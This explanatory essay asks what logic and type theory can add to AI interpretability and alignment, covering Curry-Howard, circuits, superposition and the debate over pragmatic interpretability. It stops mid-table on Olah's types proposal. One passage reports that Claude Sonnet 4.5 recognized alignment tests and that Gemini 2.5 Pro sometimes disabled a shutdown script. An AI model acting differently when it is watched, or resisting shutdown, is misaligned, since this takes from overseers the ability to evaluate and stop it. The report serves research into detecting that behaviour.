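# What Logic and Type Theory Can and Cannot Contribute to AI Interpretability and Alignment

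## Background: types, proofs and trained networks

Logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. Type theory, which is part of both logic and computer science, sorts expressions into types and specifies which operations apply to each type. Together they provide exact definitions of a proof, a program and a specification (a formal statement of what a system must do). AI interpretability is the effort to explain what trained neural networks compute, and AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Neither has definitions as exact, and some researchers have tried to borrow them from logic. How well this can work depends largely on which definitions they borrow and how much they expect from them.

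Logic and neural networks were once closer. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) notes that the 1943 paper usually credited with founding artificial neural networks presented them as logical systems. A person chose the connections in those networks, whereas modern networks get theirs from training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

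### Types and typing judgements

A typing judgement $x : T$ means that the expression $x$ has type $T$. For instance, $3 : \mathbb{N}$ means that 3 is a natural number. A type checker establishes such judgements by applying rules to the written expression, without running the program.

Given two types $A$ and $B$, a programmer can build others:

- A value of the pair type $A \times B$ consists of a value of $A$ together with a value of $B$.
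- A value of the sum type $A + B$ is a value of $A$ or a value of $B$, with a tag that marks which.
- A value of the function type $A \to B$ is a function that returns a value of $B$ whenever it receives a value of $A$.

Each construction has rules for making values and rules for using them. Wadler's *Propositions as Types* gives these rules for pairs. If $M : A$ and $N : B$, then $\langle M, N\rangle : A \times B$. If $L : A \times B$, then $\pi_1 L : A$ and $\pi_2 L : B$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ pick out the first and second components. The expression $\pi_1 3$ fits no rule because 3 is not a pair, so the checker rejects it.

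Types this simple leave most of a program's behaviour unspecified. A function of type $A \times A \to A$ may return the first component or the second, and doubling and squaring both have type $\mathbb{N} \to \mathbb{N}$. Dependent types can specify more because they can mention values. *Functional Programming in Lean*, the manual for a programming language that is also a proof assistant, gives the standard example of a list whose type records its length. `Vect String 3` is the type of lists of exactly three strings. The empty list has length 0 in its type, and adding an element to a list of length $n$ gives one of length $n + 1$. If a programmer supplies the empty list where the program needs a `Vect String 3`, the checker reports a mismatch between 0 and 3, just as it would between a number and a string.

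The manual shows the benefit with `zip`, a function that pairs up the entries of two lists. On ordinary lists, zipping the heights of Oregon's five highest peaks with those of Denmark's three yields three pairs, and the program silently drops two of the Oregon peaks. The `Vect` version has a type that requires equal lengths, so the checker rejects the same call before the program runs. The checker would still accept a faulty `zip` that paired the first Oregon peak with the last Danish one, because the lengths would be correct. Ruling out that mistake too would take a more detailed type, which someone would have to devise.

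The term "dependent type theory" also covers a family of systems rather than a single one. *Principles of Dependent Type Theory* (Angiuli and Gratzer, 2024) describes these systems as descending from work by the philosopher Per Martin-Löf in 1971. The proof assistants Lean, Rocq and Agda each use a different one as their core language.

### Syntax, semantics and soundness

Logicians separate symbols from their meanings. Syntax covers the formulas, which are strings built by fixed rules, and the permitted steps from some formulas to others. Semantics covers interpretations, which make each formula true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) calls an argument derivable if some chain of permitted steps leads from its premises to its conclusion, and valid if no interpretation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Soundness is the theorem that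 every derivable argument is valid, and completeness is the converse.

Soundness makes formal proof useful. A derivation is finite, so a person or a computer can check it line by line. If it passes, the soundness theorem guarantees that its conclusion is true in every interpretation that makes the premises true. There are usually infinitely many interpretations, so testing a sample of them could not establish this.

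Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, proved for a small programming language that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". Siek (2017), in *Revisiting "well-typed programs cannot go wrong"*, explains that "wrong" is a special value in Milner's semantics that marks a run-time type error, such as an attempt to apply a number as though it were a function. The usual modern proof shows that each step of evaluation takes a well-typed expression to another of the same type, and that a well-typed expression that has not finished evaluating always has a next step. A well-typed program can still compute the wrong tax bill or run forever. The guarantee covers every program the checker accepts, on every input, but excludes only one sort of failure. Anyone offering a comparable guarantee for an AI system has to be clear about which systems and inputs it covers and which failures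 it excludes.

Semantics can assign meanings other than true and false. *Logic and linear algebra* (Murfet, 2017) treats semantics as a structure-preserving map from syntax, and sends proofs in linear logic to linear maps between vector spaces. In linear logic, a proof uses each assumption exactly once unless a mark permits copying. Linear maps are at least the right kind of object for discussing neural networks, but the existence of this semantics does not tie any particular network to any particular proof.

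### The Curry-Howard correspondence

Reading $\times$ as "and" and $\to$ as "implies" turns the type $A \times B \to A$ into the proposition "A and B implies A". The proposition has a short proof that matches, step for step, a short program of that type. In the program, $\lambda z.\,\ldots$ denotes the function that takes an input $z$ and returns whatever follows the dot.

| Step | Proof of "A and B implies A" | Program of type $A \times B \to A$ |
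|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assume "A and B" | Take a variable $z : A \times B$ |
| 2 | Conclude A, since "A and B" yields its first half | Form $\pi_1 z : A$, the first component |
| 3 | Discharge the assumption and conclude "A and B implies A" | Bind the variable and obtain $\lambda z.\,\pi_1 z : A \times B \to A$ |

The match goes beyond the shape of the two columns. Suppose $M$ is a value of type $A$ and $N$ a value of type $B$, and someone runs the program on the pair:

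$$(\lambda z.\,\pi_1 z)\,\langle M, N\rangle \;\longrightarrow\; \pi_1 \langle M, N\rangle \;\longrightarrow\; M$$

On the logical side, this corresponds to joining a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B", then using the theorem to get A back. The rules for simplifying proofs remove this detour, discarding the proof of B and leaving the original proof of A. Wadler describes three levels of correspondence: propositions match types, proofs match programs, and simplifying a proof matches evaluating a program. The logician Haskell Curry noticed the first of these for implication in 1934. William Howard set out the full correspondence in a manuscript that circulated from 1969 and was published in 1980. The manuscript related natural deduction and the typed lambda calculus, which Gentzen and Church had devised in the 1930s for unrelated purposes.

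The correspondence is a theorem about formal systems. It requires a specific logic and a specific programming language, each with all its rules written down, and not every language qualifies. If the language allows unrestricted recursion, as most everyday languages do, a programmer can write a program of any type that loops forever, including the type that corresponds to "false". The existence of a program of a given type then no longer proves anything, which is why, as Wadler notes, the consistency of Church's typed logic depends on every program in it halting. The correspondence also doesn't apply to informal propositions. "This model will not deceive its user" has no type until someone writes it in a formal language, and most of the difficulty may be in formalizing it.

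### What training produces

A neural network is a long composition of simple numerical functions. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in those functions, and its activations are the intermediate numbers that it computes on a particular input. Training starts from random weights. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples, and the training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

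$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights together, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each weight) and $\eta$ is a small step size. The program repeats this update many times. Nothing in the procedure specifies a concept or an algorithm, and the result can be surprising. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might solve this task with simple carries, but the network learned to use a Fourier transform, which researchers only worked out afterwards.

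Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token position, a running vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, with some rescaling steps omitted, as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

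Every layer adds to the stream, so the final vector is the initial vector plus the sum of the layers' contributions. We can therefore ask how much each part contributed to an output, but the parts are not independent, because each contribution is computed from the stream as earlier layers left it.

The attention term, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between positions using several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position from the stream. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the positions available to it, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, averages the values using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. The $\mathrm{MLP}$ (multi-layer perceptron) term works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function,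 such as replacing negatives with zero, to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

The architecture makes few of the distinctions that a typed program makes. The stream is a vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$ at every layer and position, and no declaration marks one part of it as the subject of the sentence and another as the number of open brackets. If the network represents such things, researchers have to find out where.

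### Features and circuits

Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so interpreting a single neuron, which is one coordinate of an activation vector, often fails. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other patterns in the activations that represent something. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept, and that intervening on the feature change the behaviour associated with that concept. Their example is a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. They add that successful steering does not show that this direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

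One explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A plane fits only two perpendicular directions, but it can fit three arrows at 120 degrees to one another if some interference is allowed. A unit of activity along one arrow then registers as minus one half along each of the others. In hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a network can fit very many nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference is small as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are no more features than neurons, so such responses alone do not establish superposition.

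A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then label each direction based on the texts that activate it most.

A circuit is a part of the network's computation graph, made up of components and their connections, that is thought to produce some behaviour. The best-known example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads work together. The first adds to each token information about the token before it. The second uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever token followed it. To test a proposed circuit, researchers commonly define the behaviour by a dataset and measure whether the circuit alone recovers the full model's performance on it. This is one measure of faithfulness, the degree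 to which an explanation matches what the network computes. A good score covers only the inputs in the dataset, whereas Milner's theorem covers every well-typed program in its language, on every input, though it rules out only run-time type errors. This difference is a large part of why people look to logic.

### What interpretability and alignment are for

Interpretability is a vague aim without an account of what it means to understand a network. Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. They describe the work as breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. This presupposes that networks have a mechanistic description that humans can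 understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this as the guiding belief of the field and calls for mathematical work to formalize its core assumptions.

Alignment, by contrast, concerns whether a system does, and tries to do, what people want, including in situations its developers never tested. One could understand a network thoroughly and find that it pursues the wrong thing, or train a harmless network that nobody understands. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding and confirming a mechanism does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

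Still, behavioural testing is not enough for some safety questions. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing to find one does not show that the model lacks it, and a guarantee meant to hold beyond the tested inputs needs other support. Barez and colleagues say both cases call for mechanistic analysis. Both also involve claims about all inputs or all circumstances, which proofs are well suited to establish. But a proof needs a specification, and no one has a complete specification for "acts as people intend".

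### Three strengths of transfer

Transfer means using a tool from logic or type theory on a learned system. It can involve borrowing a word, borrowing a method, or applying a theorem whose assumptions the system meets, and these have very different requirements.

Sharkey and colleagues suggest thinking of networks as learning parameters that "implement neural algorithms". In the lambda calculus, an algorithm is a term with exact rules for rewriting it. Sharkey and colleagues supply no such rules for networks and do not need them, since a borrowed word only has to be useful. Although calling something in a network an algorithm proves nothing about the network, the word is useful if it leads researchers to look for intermediate steps and test what they find.

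A borrowed method has to produce results that hold up when checked. Barez and colleagues connect today's search for circuits with work in the 1990s on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a vector forward. Researchers extracted finite automata from these networks. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a table giving the next state for each current state and symbol. One way to extract one is to group similar vectors into states, record which group follows which, and merge redundant states with a textbook algorithm. The merging step has a proof but the grouping step doesn't, so whether the network follows the table on untested strings remains an empirical question. The RASP languages, whose basic operations mirror a transformer's, are a later example of this kind of borrowing.

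A theorem applies to something only if its assumptions are true of it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which the company's language model Claude wrote in Lean, largely autonomously, over 11 days. Lean's checker examines the text of a proof regardless of who or what wrote it, so the soundness of Lean's rules applies to Claude's proof just as it would to a mathematician's. Accepting the result still requires assuming that the rules are sound, that the checker follows them, and that the formal statement expresses Fermat's theorem. The conclusion is about the text of the proof and does not extend to Claude's weights or to what Claude will do on its next task.

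A theorem can also apply to a network and still be useless. For example, a programmer can give a whole transformer a type, roughly a function from lists of tokens to lists of probabilities, and the type checker will correctly accept it. But a network with random weights has the same type as the trained one, so the type cannot explain anything that training achieved.

For these reasons, an objection to one strength of transfer may not apply to the others. If the residual stream obeys no typing rules, type soundness theorems guarantee nothing about what happens in it. That is no reason to stop extracting automata, because extraction never relied on such a theorem. If an extracted automaton disagrees with its network on long strings, the extraction has failed, but the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is unaffected. That proof, though certain, is also no evidence that a language model has types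 inside it.

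## Does logical vocabulary make a learned system clearer?

Borrowing words is the least demanding kind of transfer. The case for taking them from logic rests on four premises:

1. Research on learned systems suffers from vague terms.
2. Stating what kind of thing a term denotes exposes confusions early.
3. Formal systems are readable, so a description of a network in their terms will be readable too.
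4. Clearer description leads to better methods.

Vague terms are easy to find. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, but grants that "full understanding" has no watertight definition. A commenter asked what the phrase meant and suggested three possible meanings: one person could answer any question about the system from memory, one person could answer any particular question given plenty of time to investigate, or the answers would just be more robust than those from less ambitious methods. The commenter thought the first two were unattainable, because being certain of even one answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that would overturn it. Two researchers who disagree about whether full understanding is possible may just mean different things by it.

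It is less clear whether research suffers from this. Gao points out that AI capabilities advanced very quickly even though "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is hard to define. *We are confused about agency* examines a phrase common among researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment. People usually use the phrase to argue for delaying AI until certain mathematics is done. The post, written by someone who works in that research culture, calls the phrase a signal of group membership and expresses uncertainty about whether it is true.

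### Writing down types for informal ideas

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* (2019) recommends type theory as an aid to conversation. One person tries to convey an idea while another takes notes as formally as possible, so that the first can correct the notes. The guide says that just writing down precise data types for the things under discussion can be very helpful, but it offers no data on this and introduces its advice on group research as "half-baked, ad-hoc models".

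Suppose someone says a trained model has acquired the goal of earning money. Let $O$ be the set of final outcomes, $H$ the set of complete histories, $P$ the set of things the model may have observed so far, and $A$ the set of actions. "Goal" has at least three readings here.

| Reading of "goal" | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A score for outcomes | $O \to \mathbb{R}$ | More money at the end scores higher |
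| A score for histories | $H \to \mathbb{R}$ | More money scores higher, but any lie along the way costs points |
| A disposition | $P \to A$ | The model accepts whichever offer pays more |

Suppose two histories end in exactly the same state, but only one includes a lie. A function that scores outcomes must give both the same score, so it cannot express "earn money honestly" unless the outcome contains some trace of the lie. A function that scores histories can express this goal because it can give the two different scores. Any function on outcomes also defines a function on histories, which scores each history by its final state, but some functions on histories cannot be reduced to functions on outcomes.

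A disposition contains no scores. Deriving a disposition from a score requires a model of what each action leads to and a rule for choosing. Inferring a score from a disposition is harder, because a score of zero for every history makes every disposition optimal, so behaviour alone can never determine which score a system has. Someone who sees a model accept the better-paid offers and concludes that it values money has moved from a disposition, $P \to A$, to a score, $O \to \mathbb{R}$. Writing out the types makes it obvious that this step needs an argument. This is a real gain, because people often take the step when they talk about what training has taught a model.

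The gain is limited, though. The types don't determine which reading, if any, fits a given network. For example, maximizing money and minimizing it have the same type. There is also no automatic check. Lean rejects a list of the wrong length, but here a colleague has to notice the mismatch. And a careful writer could draw all three distinctions in English.

The vocabulary of types is more useful when it exposes an assumption that a whole theory shares. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, which it can treat as a known function from actions to results. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, so it has to optimize an environment that is "not of type 'function'". This remark is informal and doesn't solve the problem, but it identifies fairly precisely the assumption that has to be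 replaced.

### The slogan that agency has type (A → B) → A

The annotation that alignment researchers repeat most often may be $(A \to B) \to A$, which Garrabrant (2018) called "the type of agency". Let $A$ be the available actions and $B$ their possible consequences. A function of type $A \to B$ is a model that predicts a consequence for each action. An agent takes in such a model and returns an action, so it has type $(A \to B) \to A$. The type is meant to express the idea that an agent acts because of what it expects the action to bring about. Argmax, the operation that finds the input with the highest output, has this type when $B$ is the real numbers.

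A function can have the type of agency and still ignore consequences. Suppose the actions are taking an umbrella or leaving it, and the consequences are getting wet or staying dry. There are four possible models: only taking the umbrella keeps you dry, only leaving it keeps you dry, you stay dry either way, or you get wet either way. A function from these four models to the two actions can take $2^4 = 16$ forms. The choice matters only under the first two models. Four of the sixteen functions pick the dry option in both of those models, and four pick the wet option in both. The other eight take the same action in both, so half of the functions with this type ignore consequences when the choice matters. Commenters on the post noticed the extreme case, a function that always returns the same action.

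Readers have had trouble with the slogan. Garrabrant had warned that the post would contain type errors and would "likely not make sense", and invited readers to take the arrows as causal arrows or as function arrows. One commenter searched a catalogue of functions in the programming language Haskell for the type and found nothing. Another read the arrows as logical implication. A third wondered whether the loop between two agents responding to each other resembled a cycle in majority voting. A reader of an online introduction to type theory said they always got confused by "type signature" in texts on other subjects, and asked what people mean by the type of an agent.

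The logical reading leads to a precise and rather deflating result. Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, a single program with this type for all $A$ and $B$ would prove "if A implies B, then A". That is not a theorem, because when A is false "A implies B" is true and the conclusion fails. The agent therefore needs some extra knowledge K. The commenter who tried this reading showed that in classical logic K has to imply A all by itself. Suppose K holds. If A implies B, then K and that implication together give A, by assumption. If A does not imply B, then A is true and B false, so A holds again. B has dropped out, and with it the idea of acting for the sake of something. (Constructive logic, which doesn't allow this argument by cases, permits a weaker K.)

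The notation still helped in the comments. Write $f$ for the agent's model and $k$ for the agent, so that $k(f)$ is the action it chooses. The agent aims at the outcome $f(k(f))$. If $t$ is the function that gives the true consequences, the agent gets $t(k(f))$. When the umbrella has a hole, $f(k(f))$ is "dry" and $t(k(f))$ is "wet". This may be the most useful distinction in the discussion for alignment. The benefit came from giving the two functions different names rather than from their types, since $f$ and $t$ both have type $A \to B$ and a type checker would not detect it if someone confused them.

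Another commenter recognized the type from Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva's work on selection functions. If one selection function chooses from $A$ and another from $B$, and both have consequences in the same set $C$, they can be combined into one that chooses a pair from $A \times B$. The annotation was useful here because it led to existing mathematics.

Elsewhere, logical vocabulary has become slang. In a comment on Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a researcher said that describing forecasting work as "marginalist" was "a type error". No one had assigned any types, so "category mistake" would have worked as well.

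### How much of the readability is in the names?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) attacks the assumption that formal systems are readable. The argument starts from a causal diagram of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The words play no part in the mathematics, and the same diagram fits a different subject just as well, so it is less transparent than it looks.

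| Node | Depends on | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| X4F | nothing | season | season |
| Q7B | X4F | sprinkler | room temperature |
| M2K | X4F | rain | exercise |
| Z9D | Q7B, M2K | wet sidewalk | sleep quality |
| T5R | Z9D | slippery sidewalk | next day's productivity |

A program that used the diagram would run identically with only the first two columns. Wentworth defines interpretability as the problem of connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. By that definition, someone has to check that a node called "tree" robustly tracks trees, just as they would for a neuron that seems to respond to trees, and the name is a distraction. Wentworth adds that with neural networks, our ignorance is at least obvious.

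McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent. He proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two named nodes. Renaming one node produces IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which "looks much more dubious".

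Type names can mislead in the same way. If a researcher labels one part of a network's residual stream "Belief" and another "Desire", a type checker would give the same results with the names G0034 and G1073. But the rules attached to types survive renaming. If the type of `zip` requires two lists of equal length, a checker still rejects a call with lists of unequal length after every name in the program has been scrambled.

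The same goes for the causal diagram. Suppose each of its five nodes has two possible values. A full table of probabilities for all combinations needs $2^5 - 1 = 31$ numbers. The diagram needs one for X4F, two each for Q7B and M2K, four for Z9D and two for T5R, which makes 11. It also implies that once we know the value of Z9D, the three nodes before it add nothing to a prediction of T5R. All of this remains true when the nodes' names are random strings. Wentworth grants that the diagram is useful in these ways but does not count this as interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, count knowledge of mechanisms as understanding if it allows people to predict behaviour, and by that standard the diagram still has some value without meaningful names. The disagreement is partly about what "interpretable" means, but on either meaning the logical notation doesn't connect the symbols to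 the world.

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that size also matters. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is easier to read. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, neither is readable and the comparison is pointless. The commenter would have accepted a weaker title saying that logical and probabilistic systems can also be inscrutable messes.

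The objection is right about the small case. Anyone can work through the 11 numbers above on paper, whatever the nodes are called. But another commenter asked why the small model is small. A probabilistic program can need far fewer parameters than a neural network when people already understand the process well enough to constrain it, or when the data are too noisy to support a more detailed model. Otherwise, the commenter expected it to need about as many. If that is right, the five-parameter model is readable largely because someone understood the process beforehand, and nobody has done that for a language model.

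Small size doesn't guarantee that a trained network is readable either, as the modular-addition network showed. In January 2026 a post called *AlgZoo* presented "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters", well under the 5,000 in the commenter's example. Size and names both matter, and a logical description of a large network could easily have thousands of clauses about symbols that nobody can identify. The argument in the comments also relies entirely on thought experiments. A fair test would measure how well people can predict a system's behaviour from a formal description with meaningless names.

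### Does clarity lead to methods?

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, has given the most prominent statement of the hope that mathematics can help explain AI systems. In his TIME essay *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundation precisely and rigorously. In an interview for Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he asks how anyone can look at the "pile of numbers" inside a neural network and extract what it has learned, and says that the right ideas for safe superintelligence do not exist yet.

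Tsimerman has a professional stake in the answer. Nichols (2026) reported in July that Tsimerman was joining OpenAI, in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. In September, Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, of which he is co-founder and scientific director. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) gives the institute's aim as "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI risks. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, so it has no record to judge yet.

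A general hope about mathematics gives little support to type theory. In *Curry-Howard and Machine Learning*, a discussion on a forum for category theorists, Gélineau (2024) asked how to correct a table posted online. The table added a machine learning column to the Curry-Howard correspondence between logic and type theory. Kevin Arlin questioned whether a correct version existed. Arlin wrote that Curry-Howard is "actual math, not just vague analogies", and that there was no reason to expect more than analogies from the new column.

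John Baez, a mathematical physicist, replied that logic and programming have a solid relationship with linear algebra, which machine learning uses heavily, but did not claim that this relationship sheds light on machine learning. Mike Stay, who had written about the relationship with Baez, found the third column "more like symbolism than functoriality", meaning that it set similar-looking items side by side without a map that preserves how they combine. Stay also noted that networks apply nonlinear functions, and had not seen anyone define the set of functions learnable in a particular framework and build the right kind of category from it.

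Jean-Baptiste Vienney disagreed with part of Arlin's contrast, arguing that people rarely state even Curry-Howard as a precise isomorphism and that the intuition matters most. For a fixed logic and a fixed language the correspondence is exact, though he may be right about how people use the name. Nobody in the discussion identified anything a network does that corresponds to simplifying a proof. Several participants pointed instead to work that describes the computation of gradients in category theory, which has its own axioms and doesn't need the analogy with proofs.

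One can therefore object to the table and still share Tsimerman's hope. Some testimony supports that hope. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theoretical alignment, reports that a formal principle gave rise to many concrete technical problems, and that progress on those problems brought philosophical clarity, which led to further technical progress. This is an insider's account of work still under way, but in it clarity came from solving problems at least as much as it preceded them. MIRI wrote that solutions to its theoretical problems were meant to resolve confusions about ideas such as "alignment", rather than to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned system. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* also argues for patience, since early rigorous work may not resemble what people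 ultimately want to discuss, and concedes that many guesses will reach dead ends.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how patient they can be. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in late 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now works on what it calls proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a real safety goal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presents the change as a way to ground research in results that people can check today. Neel Nanda, a founding figure of the field, told Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

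Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of directions described earlier, bears on the premise that clarity leads to methods. For much of 2024 the team judged autoencoders by how well they rebuilt a model's activations for a given number of active directions. This measure has an exact definition, but it was hard to learn from because nobody could say what a lower but still non-zero error meant for understanding the model. The team also predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable directions would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but tests showed this was mostly false. The autoencoders did prove useful for discovering unexpected things inside models, but the team learned far more from the tests than from the error curves.

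Crude methods sometimes did better. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests but had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, and the team had not needed to define "goal" or "self-preservation" to get this result.

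Gao, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, defends the ambitious aim with an analogy from programming. A programmer can look for a bug by printing out a few values at a time, or can open a debugger and discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao adds that understanding why a method works should also help predict when it will stop working on future models. Gao sees progress since 2022, when researchers used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple language behaviour. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and tested these circuits by replacing everything outside them with average activations. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models to have sparse connections, whereas the earlier researchers studied an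 existing model.

Gao does not propose to wait for better definitions either. The strongest available measures of understanding currently give every technique a score of zero, so Gao wants the field to start with weaker measures and replace them as their flaws appear. Both camps therefore expect clarity to come from testing, but they differ on what to test. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the DeepMind approach will select the wrong work. Interpretability methods take a lot of work, and if they have to beat easier methods that ignore a model's internals, the field will keep whatever wins the comparison, even if it doesn't give understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their discoveries around practical benefits within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should do undirected work,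 but says the field has too much of it.

This leaves room for logical vocabulary on terms both camps could accept. For projects that aim at understanding, the DeepMind team accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, provided the understanding matters for safety. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether a network could have a correct mechanistic explanation for every small region of the data but no single explanation that covers all the regions. The commenter approached this through sheaves, a mathematical tool for deciding when local descriptions fit together into a global one. The question might yield a falsifiable prediction, since someone could look for a network whose local explanations don't fit together. A claim that a network has types would need a similar prediction, such as that swapping two activations of the same type leaves the network's computation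 intact while swapping two of different types breaks it.

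## Types inside a network

"Types inside a network" can mean types that a designer imposes before training or types that an observer attributes afterwards. A designer imposes types by fixing the shape of an array or building the architecture around a kind of data, and these types hold whatever the weights turn out to be. An observer attributes types on finding that the network treats some activations as numbers, say, and others as names. These attributions are empirical claims about one particular set of weights, so they need tests, such as swapping activations.

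*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes one such test. The researchers hypothesized that their network kept numerical constants and variable names in separate subspaces of its 512-dimensional residual stream. They trained classifiers to find the 10 components that predicted constants and the 26 that predicted names, then swapped only those components between runs on different programs. The label "constant" is justified if swapping its components changes only which number the network uses. As with features, a classifier's success would not be enough, because the network must also use the information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) further requires that the activations be able to misrepresent the property they stand for.

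### Types that a designer imposes

The most familiar imposed types are tensor shapes. A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape is the list of its dimensions. A layer that expects four numbers will produce an error if it gets three, but the shape doesn't specify what the four numbers stand for. In *Encoding architecture algebra*, Bersier and Chen-Lin (2024) complain that the major software frameworks rely mainly on the tensor as a catch-all type.

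Richer types are possible. Paszke, Johnson and colleagues (2021) designed a programming language that treats an array as a function on a typed set of indices. A list of scores for words is then a function from words to numbers, and looking up a sentence position in it can be an error even if there are as many positions as words. Bersier and Chen-Lin build the network itself from the type of its input, which can combine tensors, pairs, tagged sums and multisets (unordered collections). For a patient's record made up of a blood pressure and a multiset of symptoms, their rules assemble an encoder whose output cannot depend on the order of the symptoms. This guarantee holds for every setting of the weights. But each encoder ends by flattening its input into a learned vector, and after that no type separates the blood pressure from the symptoms.

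### Olah's proposal

The best-known attempt to find types in what a network learns is a 2015 blog post, *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming*, by Chris Olah, who later became a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability. The post compares the representations at a network's layers to types, because both are ways of encoding some kind of data, types in bits and representations in vectors. Just as two functions compose only if their types agree, two layers work together only if the first produces the representation that the second takes as input. Training brings the layers into agreement.

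This idea has some merit, because two parts of a network can have compatible shapes and still use different representations. Suppose one network stores "cat" as $(1,0)$ and "dog" as $(0,1)$, while another swaps the two vectors and has later layers adjusted to match. The two networks behave identically. If the first half of one is joined to the second half of the other, the shapes fit and the software accepts the hybrid, but it classifies every cat as a dog. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which applying a linear transformation to a model's word vectors and the inverse transformation to the next weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Olah's "representation" is a reasonable name for whatever has to match between the halves. However, the post didn't supply rules for deriving one representation from others, and a type checker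 needs such rules.

Olah also matched common architectures with standard patterns in functional programming.

| Network | Functional program | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that reads a sequence | Fold | One function combines a running result with each item in turn |
| Recurrent network that generates a sequence | Unfold | One function repeatedly turns a state into an item and a new state |
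| Convolutional layer | Map over windows | One function acts on every small neighbourhood |
| Recursive network on a parse tree | Fold over a tree | One function combines the results from the branches |

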